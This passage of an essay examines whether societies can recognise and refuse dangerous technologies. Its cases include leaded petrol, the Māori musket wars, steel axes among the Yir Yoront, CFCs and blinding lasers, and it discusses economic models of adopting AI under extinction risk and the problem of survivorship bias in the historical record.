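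The committee had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, as long as makers and dealers followed safety rules. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease that such a short study would miss, and urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed that year, but for the next 40 years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory depended on industry money.

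Everyone at the conference knew that large doses of lead could kill, but nobody knew whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes were harmful. Kehoe argued that the body could get rid of small amounts, and that some lead was natural because even villagers in rural Mexico had it in their bodies. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural level of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests, although none of them had shown symptoms of poisoning.

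Leaded petrol was therefore partly a failure of recognition. Those who approved it in 1926 knew that it endangered workers, but had only a credible warning that it endangered the public. Even a firm finding might not have deterred buyers, because a driver breathed very little of the lead from his own car. As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 of a town's 100,000 people drive. Leaded petrol saves each driver $20 a year, and the lead from each car does $50 of harm, spread evenly over the town. Together, the drivers save $400,000 and cause $1 million of harm, or $10 per person. Each driver is still $10 better off. The other 80,000 people, including all the children, are each $10 worse off, and they can't reduce the harm by refusing to buy leaded petrol because they don't buy any.

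A government can refuse a harmful technology on people's behalf, as the American government eventually did with leaded petrol. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how EPA proposed its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972, when few published studies supported one. The official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support it. EPA relied on evidence that lead in the blood disturbed the production of haem, part of the molecule that carries oxygen, and treated this as an early sign of damage to the nervous system. It held that the Clean Air Act allowed prudent measures without irrefutable proof of harm. Manufacturers challenged the final rule in court and lost in 1976. EPA had an easier task than it did with asbestos 15 years later, when judges required it to show that no less burdensome remedy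 would be adequate.

A change in car design also helped the phase-out. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins the catalyst, so owners of these cars needed unleaded petrol whether or not they were worried about their health. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's warning, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

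Makers of the lead additive resisted its removal from petrol until late in the process. When New Zealand was phasing out lead in the 1990s, Octel, one of these companies, ran newspaper advertisements headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. Octel compared high-octane unleaded petrol to asbestos and cigarettes because its exhaust was likely to contain more benzene. It did not mention that leaded petrol also contained probable carcinogens, which refiners added to keep lead from building up in the engine. In late 1994 the energy minister began to waver over the phase-out, citing concerns about benzene.

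In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated how much childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015. They used national blood tests for 1976 onwards and inferred children's blood lead in earlier years from leaded petrol sales. They then used earlier studies of children to convert blood lead levels into IQ loss. They estimated a total loss of 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and nearly 6 for those born in the late 1960s. The figures for people born before the 1970s are the least certain because they rely on petrol sales rather than childhood blood tests. The total also includes the effects of lead from paint and other sources.

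American stock-car racing, which was exempt from the ban on leaded petrol and used it until 2007, provides better evidence than lost IQ points on whether the fuel did net harm to survival. Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik (2021) compared places near racetracks with others, before and after the switch to unleaded fuel, and found that leaded races had raised death rates among elderly people. Refiners could have supplied the benefit of leaded petrol in other ways, with alcohol or more expensive refining. Leaded petrol therefore probably did net harm to survival, though no one seems to have calculated the balance for the whole period.

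### Rivals and muskets

A society may adopt a dangerous technology because it fears what will happen if only its rival has it. Suppose two societies, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a new weapon. In this table, the first number in each cell is the outcome for A, the second is the outcome for B, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
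| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by refraining. A therefore does better by adopting, whether or not B adopts, and the same is true of B. Both adopt and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. More research into the weapon's dangers would not help, because both societies already know every number in the table.

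An agreement can help if someone enforces it. Any penalty for adoption greater than 1 makes refraining the better choice, whatever the other society does. The societies can also enforce an agreement themselves if they face the same choice every year and each will adopt permanently as soon as the other does. A society that breaks the agreement then gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping it is better as long as next year's outcome matters at least a third as much as this year's. But the threat of retaliation does not work if the first to adopt can destroy its rival before the rival responds. It also requires each side to notice quickly when the other adopts, which is easier with battleships than with something people can build in secret. The same problem can arise between companies, including competing AI developers.

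Māori in New Zealand faced a similar choice in the early nineteenth century, when European traders began selling muskets. In about 1807 Ngāpuhi, from the far north, took a few muskets into battle at Moremonui and still lost to Ngāti Whātua, who fought with traditional weapons. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika returned from a journey to England and Sydney with several hundred muskets. Over the next few years his forces defeated peoples across much of the North Island who had few or no guns. Others then hurried to buy guns, paying with flax, potatoes and other goods, some of which captives produced.

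Most estimates of the number killed in the fighting between about 1806 and 1845 range from 20,000 to 40,000. The Māori population was perhaps 100,000 when James Cook arrived in 1769, and the demographer Ian Pool puts it at 70,000 to 90,000 in 1840. If 20,000 people died over 40 years, the wars killed about one person in 200 each year. All these figures are uncertain because nobody counted the population or the dead at the time, and new diseases were also killing people.

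Some historians doubt that muskets caused the wars. In *Taua* (2003), Angela Ballara argues that the wars continued earlier conflicts and followed Māori custom, which required a group to answer an injury or insult to maintain its standing. On this view, many of the campaigns would have happened anyway, with traditional weapons. James Belich has suggested that "potato wars" might be as good a name as "Musket Wars", because the new crop fed large war parties on long expeditions. Muskets may still have made the wars deadlier and more one-sided, but the number of deaths they added is unknown and certainly smaller than the total.

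The case fits part of the table well, because a group without muskets was in serious danger once its enemies had them and so could not safely refuse them. The top-left cell fits less well, because Māori groups were already at war with one another before they had guns. The fighting also declined in the 1830s as muskets became common everywhere. Missionaries and exhaustion may have contributed, but if the balance of arms also helped, the most dangerous period was when only some groups had guns. The case is good evidence that rivalry can force adoption, but weaker evidence that muskets left Māori as a whole worse off than if no one had bought them.

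The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 800 km east of New Zealand, are a more extreme example of being left behind. They had a long-standing law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two Taranaki groups arrived with guns. The Moriori met to discuss resistance and decided to keep their law. The Māori killed some 300 of them and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population fell from about 1,600 in 1835 to roughly 100 in 1862, after years of slavery and disease. The Moriori had given up war rather than a particular weapon, but their fate shows that restraint can be disastrous when a neighbour does not share it.

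### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

A technology might also benefit its users while weakening their society. The standard example comes from *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952) by the American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who lived with the Yir Yoront of Cape York in northern Australia in the 1930s.

The Yir Yoront had made stone axes, and according to Sharp much of their social life depended on them. The stone came from quarries 400 miles to the south, and men obtained it through chains of trading partners, whom they met at large annual gatherings. Women used axes constantly, especially for firewood, but only men owned them. Women had to borrow them from husbands or male relatives, and each loan confirmed who had authority over whom. The axe also appeared in myths that explained where each clan's possessions came from.

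Missionaries gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, including women and young men. Older men who distrusted the mission sometimes had to borrow an axe from people who had once borrowed from them. Trading partnerships lost much of their purpose, and no myth explained the steel axe. Sharp thought the resulting confusion foreshadowed the collapse of Yir Yoront culture, and perhaps the end of the group itself.

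If Sharp was right, each person had a good reason to accept an axe, and nobody could protect the institutions that the axes undermined. This resembles an external cost, except that the harm falls on shared customs rather than on identifiable neighbours. But the young men and women who gained independence may not have seen the change as harmful.

Critics object that Sharp's account underplays colonial disruption. Sharp himself describes how cattle drovers killed about 30 Aboriginal people near the Mitchell River in 1864, and the mission followed in the early twentieth century. Queensland law gave officials wide power over where Aboriginal people lived and worked. The mission that supplied the steel axes was also changing the Yir Yoront's religion, diet and way of life, so observing the Yir Yoront alone could not separate the effects of the axes from the mission's other effects.

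The Siane of highland New Guinea are a useful comparison because steel axes reached them through local trade before Europeans governed them. In *From Stone to Steel*, Richard Salisbury (1962) estimated that the share of men's working time needed for subsistence fell from about 80 to 50 per cent. The men spent much of the saved time on ceremonies, politics and fighting. Siane society changed considerably but did not collapse. The Yir Yoront also survived as a people, and many of their descendants live in the towns of Kowanyama and Pormpuraaw. Sharp convincingly explains how a tool can upset relations of authority, but he does not show that steel axes harmed survival overall.

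### Accepting a risk of extinction for growth

People may also accept a known risk to get something they want, as workers do when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. If people typically want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) applies this reasoning to a technology that might kill everyone. He divides $10 million by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left to live, which gives $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

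In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. Society should continue as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life:

growth rate ≥ annual risk × value of a year of life (measured in years of consumption)

At the start, the right-hand side is 1 per cent × 6, or 6 per cent. This is less than 10 per cent, so society should use the AI. As people grow richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the two sides are then equal.

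How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With bounded utility, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, at a rate set by a parameter called risk aversion. Jones's results are as follows.

| Utility | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
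|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Bounded, risk aversion 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Bounded, risk aversion 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Two calculations give the logarithmic result. The value of a year of life rises by one unit each time the natural logarithm of consumption rises by one, so it goes from 6 to 10 when consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent annual growth, compounded continuously, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 per cent annual risk is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent.

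Clancy describes the choice as one between growth of 2 per cent a year and growth of 10 per cent. In the simple model, however, 2 per cent is only a point of comparison, and consumption stays constant once society turns the AI off. Jones includes ordinary growth of 2 per cent in a second model, where society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The highest acceptable risk in that model is about 35 per cent with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9 per cent with risk aversion of 2 and 1.9 per cent with risk aversion of 3. The broad conclusion therefore still holds when ordinary growth is included.

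The decision depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the expected loss at the start is 12 per cent of consumption. This exceeds the 10 per cent gain, so society should never begin, whichever kind of utility it has. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how the trade-off works, not to make a forecast.

If utility is bounded, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable one-off risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, assuming risk aversion of 2. If the AI also halved the ordinary death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would be 29 per cent. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do, and they directly offset the risk of death.

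The model describes what a planner who cares equally about everyone should choose, so it does not predict what real people would do. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's own risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks are lower. People also differ in how much risk they accept. The poor have more to gain from extra consumption, and in slides on the same model, Jones (2025) asks whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk-averse. If people like those in the first row of the table make the decision, everyone else will also face the 33 per cent risk that those people accept.

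The modest risks matter as much to the refusal claim as the large one. Even the most cautious society in the table knowingly accepts a 2 per cent chance of extinction for a 27 per cent rise in consumption. That is a good choice by the society's own values, but the technology it adopts makes extinction more likely and saves no lives in return. If "in time" refers to the moment when the risk stops being worthwhile, all four premises could be true of such a society and the conclusion would still be false.

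The model partly supports the refusal claim, because in it people accept less risk as they grow richer. Clancy presents some evidence that this is already happening. Drugs and medical devices were long about 2 per cent of American patents and are now more than 10 per cent. He also describes a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which larger economies create greater dangers, so a society can spend more and more on safety and still become less safe for a time.

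### When adoption is hard to undo

In Jones's model, society knows the risk from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead consider a technology whose danger people learn about only gradually. In their model, many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have a disastrous flaw, some of the industries already using it will be unable to switch back.

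A simplified example shows why gradual adoption is best. Suppose an industry would gain 1 unit this year by switching to a new technology. A disaster has a 10 per cent chance of occurring this year, and if it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the industry cannot switch back. If the industry would lose 40 units by being stuck, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40, or 2 units, which is more than the gain, so it should wait. An industry that would lose only 10 units has an expected loss of 0.5 and should switch now. If several years pass without a disaster and the annual chance falls to 2 per cent, the more dangerous industry's expected loss falls to 0.4, and that industry should switch too. The safest industries therefore switch first, and others follow as confidence grows.

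In an example with more realistic figures, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. The new technology has a 20 per cent chance of having the flaw, and if it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half the industries using it would then be unable to stop, and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, adoption should not reach all industries until about 40 years have passed. If no disaster has happened by then, the estimated chance of a flaw has fallen from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

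If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years, which is surprisingly slow for a better technology. In this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it fails. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices little. Under the model's formula, the first industries should adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18, while the most dangerous ones should wait longer.

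Private firms move faster than this because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. In the simplified example, a firm that would bear a quarter of the 40 units of damage has an expected loss of 0.5 and switches at once, although society should wait. Industries can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that spreading disinformation with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so a very dangerous use might come first. A tax on every user of the technology would slow adoption without correcting the order. A separate tax for each industry or a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones could correct it, but the government would need to know roughly where the dangers lie.

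These results depend on several assumptions. If every industry could switch back immediately, the expected loss from being stuck would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. The results also assume that the possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities. In an appendix to the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) keep the damage constant instead. Optimal adoption is then much faster, and faster improvement speeds it up. They think growing damage is the more natural assumption for AI. This is plausible for deliberate misuse, since a more capable tool can do more harm, but less obvious for accidents, which better technology may also prevent.

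The most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a technology used everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 35 in each period. The expected result in the first period is 10 − 10.5, a loss of 0.5. If use everywhere is certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful, and people can stop if it is, they gain 7 on average in the second period, so they should adopt it everywhere from the start to find out.

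If people cannot stop using the technology once they adopt it, adopting it everywhere loses 0.5 in both periods. In Gans's model, the best choice is then to start with a little under half of the economy and expand only if no harm appears, which gives an expected gain of about 1.1. People therefore have a reason to be cautious when they cannot reverse a decision, even if they can learn about the technology only by using it.

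Both accounts of learning have difficulty with delayed harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that, if the flaw exists, a disaster is about equally likely to strike in any year, so every quiet year is some reassurance. With a material like asbestos, whose cancers take at least 20 years to appear, the first 20 quiet years provide almost no reassurance. Adopting such a material quickly in order to learn would be worse, because harm that could no longer be prevented would build up long before the evidence arrived. With leaded petrol, the danger to refinery workers who made the additive became clear within about two years, but decades of driving did not reveal the danger to children until researchers thought to look for it and had new ways of measuring lead.

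*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose use cannot be scaled back and which people can learn about both by waiting and by using it. The paper recommends that a regulator cap how far firms may expand its use in each period, and raise the cap as reassuring evidence comes in. A firm usually knows more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The cap stops it from expanding too fast but lets it go more slowly if it privately learns of a danger. The paper proves that, in this model, no other policy has a better worst-case result across everything the firm might know or want. The proof assumes that the regulator can work out the best path of expansion from public evidence and enforce the cap on everyone. A government that fears a foreign rival may be unwilling to enforce it.

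## Technologies that were refused, and what the record leaves out

People have held back from some technologies that could have brought them money, military power or better health. These cases are the best evidence for the refusal claim because they show that restraint is possible even when someone stands to gain. But people have also refused technologies that would probably have saved lives, and the historical record can't include a disaster that nobody survived to record.

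### Valuable technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of its drawbacks. The project counts only drawbacks that would not directly affect whoever made the decision. A firm would qualify if it dropped a product to spare strangers, but not if it did so for fear of lawsuits. This test is demanding because self-interest gives people the least reason for restraint when the harm falls on others.

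AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes three investigated cases, with very rough estimates of what people gave up. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then investigate the promising ones. A list made this way can prove that restraint happens, but not how common it is.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
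|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | International organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Climate scientists long treated it as taboo, and campaigners have stopped even small experiments. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. Ethics boards rarely allow this, and nobody ran a challenge trial of a Covid vaccine until several vaccines had won approval. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this caution to one-sided incentives. Regulators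 take the blame when something they approve goes wrong, but they get little credit when it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for blocking something good.

AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone in its own cases was really tempted to go ahead. Society would have gained a great deal from earlier Covid vaccines, but Pfizer might have sold few extra doses by finishing two months sooner. Money also explains part of the nuclear case. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American utilities were delaying reactors well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Nuclear power was also slowed rather than refused, since it still supplies about 9 per cent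 of the world's electricity.

A bigger weakness of these cases as support for the refusal claim is that, by AI Impacts' estimates, two of the three technologies would have saved lives. If those estimates are right, people can refuse a valuable technology but do not reliably identify harmful ones.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a co-founder of AI Impacts, gives a longer list of technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed down over safety or ethics. It includes fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and several kinds of weapon. She argues from these examples that restraint is commonplace. In one of them, caution may have been deadly. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, though by her figure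 the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace also thinks that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay supports her point, but it also makes restraint harder to identify. Penicillin went undeveloped for years although nobody was refusing it, so a technology's absence does not prove that people judged it too dangerous.

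### Human cloning and blinding lasers

No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child, although Dolly, a cloned sheep, was born in 1996. One reason is that cloning is dangerous. The Scottish team made 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by the same method in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two live births. A doctor who tried this with people would put many women through failed pregnancies and might produce very sick children.

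Demand for human cloning is also weak. Couples who cannot conceive can usually turn to IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves badly enough to take such risks. Cost probably matters less, since some owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dog. Many people would object to human cloning even if it were safe, and dozens of countries prohibit it. The United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in 2005, but the declaration was not binding and passed by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

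People have refused human cloning because of the danger to the child and on moral grounds, and weak demand has made the refusal easy. This is little evidence of how societies respond to threats to their survival, because a few cloned children would not endanger anyone else. Such restraint can also be fragile, as a related case in gene editing shows. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and he went to prison only after the children had been born.

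Governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could damage a soldier's eyes from a long distance, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against the weapons, arguing that permanent blindness was a needlessly cruel injury. In October 1995 governments agreed a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States cancelled its portable laser weapon the same month.

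Danger was the main reason for the ban on blinding laser weapons. The weapons were not especially expensive, and some armies clearly wanted them. But the armies gave up little, because they could still shoot enemy soldiers, and the protocol allows lasers that measure distance, guide missiles or dazzle people temporarily. Commanders also had to consider that an enemy could use the weapons to blind their troops. Nuclear weapons are far more dangerous, yet the states that rely on them have not given them up. The laser ban is good evidence that rivals can renounce a dangerous weapon if they have adequate alternatives, but it does not show what they would do if the weapon could decide a war.

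### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The strongest case for the refusal claim is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used for decades and then abandoned. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, who had earlier put lead into petrol, helped to develop CFCs as a replacement. CFCs are neither toxic nor flammable, and Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls the switch a case of the market working well to reduce risk. Manufacturers later used CFCs in aerosol sprays, foams and air conditioners.

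In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

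Molina and Rowland had a theory but no measurements showing a loss of ozone. Even so, many Americans stopped buying aerosols that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Manufacturers disputed the theory, and other uses of CFCs continued to grow. In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. No one had predicted such a large loss. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

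Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the first warning. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, although aircraft flying into it that month collected the most convincing evidence. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty to end nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

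Substitutes made the agreement much easier. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as a treaty became probable. CFC manufacturers could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty also addressed competition from rivals by barring members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. Every country eventually joined.

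The first substitutes also caused problems. Many hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone, trap thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. A 2016 amendment to the treaty requires countries to cut back on HFCs. Scientists expect the amendment to avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100 (Braun, 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*).

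The Montreal Protocol has ended the use of nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it bans, but much of the harm was already unavoidable by 1987 because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries. The last full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

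The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds circling the Antarctic. It also cites an estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels. Since 2000, those levels have fallen about a third of the way back to what they were before the hole appeared.

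An exemption in the treaty may be a more lasting problem. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they estimated that about 3.6 per cent escapes and found that use of these substances as raw materials grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

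People did not refuse CFCs at first, and had used them for more than half a century by the time of the Montreal Protocol. But they recognised the danger before it had caused mass deaths, and phased them out. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. All four premises held reasonably well in the end, partly because few firms made the chemicals and the thinning ozone threatened decision-makers as well as everyone else. Asbestos, by contrast, had mainly threatened workers, and leaded petrol had done much of its harm to children.

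### Do people also refuse harmless things?

If people often refused harmless technologies, their refusals would be weak evidence that they can recognise harm, because they might simply dislike new things. Hansen and Tickner looked into this for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, where most of the other chapters describe warnings that people ignored. According to the European Environment Agency, which published both volumes, only five of their 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

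Their chapter builds on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions:

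- The authorities suspected a risk and took regulatory action against it.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the suspected risk did not exist.

The researchers checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national ones, and turned to individual studies where neither existed. They found that the risk was real in about a third of the cases, including acid rain, which had damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, including cancer from mobile phones, they thought the evidence was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that had led to no regulation, or disputes in which critics had looked at only one of several risks.

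Four cases remained. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return, but the disease did not. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener. American regulators were also reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

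Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their finding is useful against anyone who cites all 88 cases as proof of needless regulation, but it does not establish how common false alarms are. The 88 are the cases that critics happened to write about, just as the missed warnings are the ones that editors happened to choose. The standard is also uneven, because an uncertain case does not count as a false alarm. The total could therefore rise as evidence comes in, such as the 2024 review for the World Health Organization which found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. If half of the 29 or so uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and governments had regulated them, there would be about 19 false alarms, or more than one in five.

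The definition also leaves out two relevant kinds of mistake. It covers only government action, so it excludes the British parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link with autism. Large studies found no link, but by 2003 only about 80 per cent of young children in England were getting the vaccine. The definition is also limited to risks that do not exist, although critics complain about heavy regulation of small risks too. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, so restrictions on nuclear power can't count as a false alarm. Those restrictions may still have caused deaths if utilities burned coal instead, because coal smoke kills far more people for the same amount of electricity.

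Of the four genuine false alarms, only saccharin and food irradiation were technologies that the authorities discouraged without good reason. The other two, the maize and swine flu programmes, were mistaken attempts to use more of a technology. Strep A vaccines, challenge trials and the measles vaccine are probably further examples of unjustified refusal, so people do seem to refuse beneficial things fairly often. Their record of restraint is therefore evidence of caution, which leads them to refuse some harmful technologies and some useful ones.

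### What nobody can count

A successful refusal leaves little evidence. Nobody knows how many soldiers blinding lasers would have injured, and a government that bans a dangerous product can't point to the people who would have died, so even a correct ban may look like needless caution. Many refusals happen earlier, when an engineer or a manager quietly drops an idea. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) makes this point about AI, where researchers mostly study systems that companies have released and know little about decisions not to build one. Historians probably underestimate how often people decide against a technology.

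The record also gives a misleading picture of past fears because of survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that lasted long enough to be observed. In a public debate in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued against alarm about AI by listing earlier fears that had come to nothing, such as Socrates's fear that writing would weaken people's memories and the Church's fear of the printing press. A list of mistaken fears leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, because the people who warned about those were right. It therefore shows only that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that turn out to be safe.

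The best reply is that historians can correct this bias by including the failures. Asbestos killed a great many people, but many others survived to record the harm. A complete list of credible warnings, right and wrong, might still show that most were wrong, and people do live much longer than they did before industrial technology. The objection about survivorship doesn't refute these points, but it does show that a list of mistaken fears is no substitute for a complete list, which nobody seems to have compiled.

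The correction fails for a technology that destroys the society that would have recorded it. Neighbours may record how a single society destroyed itself, but nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone. Any list we can read therefore contains no such case, however dangerous technology is.

Suppose a society adopts 1,000 technologies, of which 999 do 1 unit of good each and one does 10,000 units of harm. The total is 999 − 10,000, or −9,001, so the average technology does about 9 units of harm even though 99.9 per cent of them were beneficial. If the harmful one comes last, the record up to that point shows 999 successes and an average of +1.

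A long run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. If each new technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being disastrous, the chance of 999 of them all being safe is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. With these values, adopting technologies without checking them does more good than harm only if each technology's chance of disaster is below about 1 in 10,000. A society would need a clean record of about 30,000 technologies to be 95 per cent confident of that.

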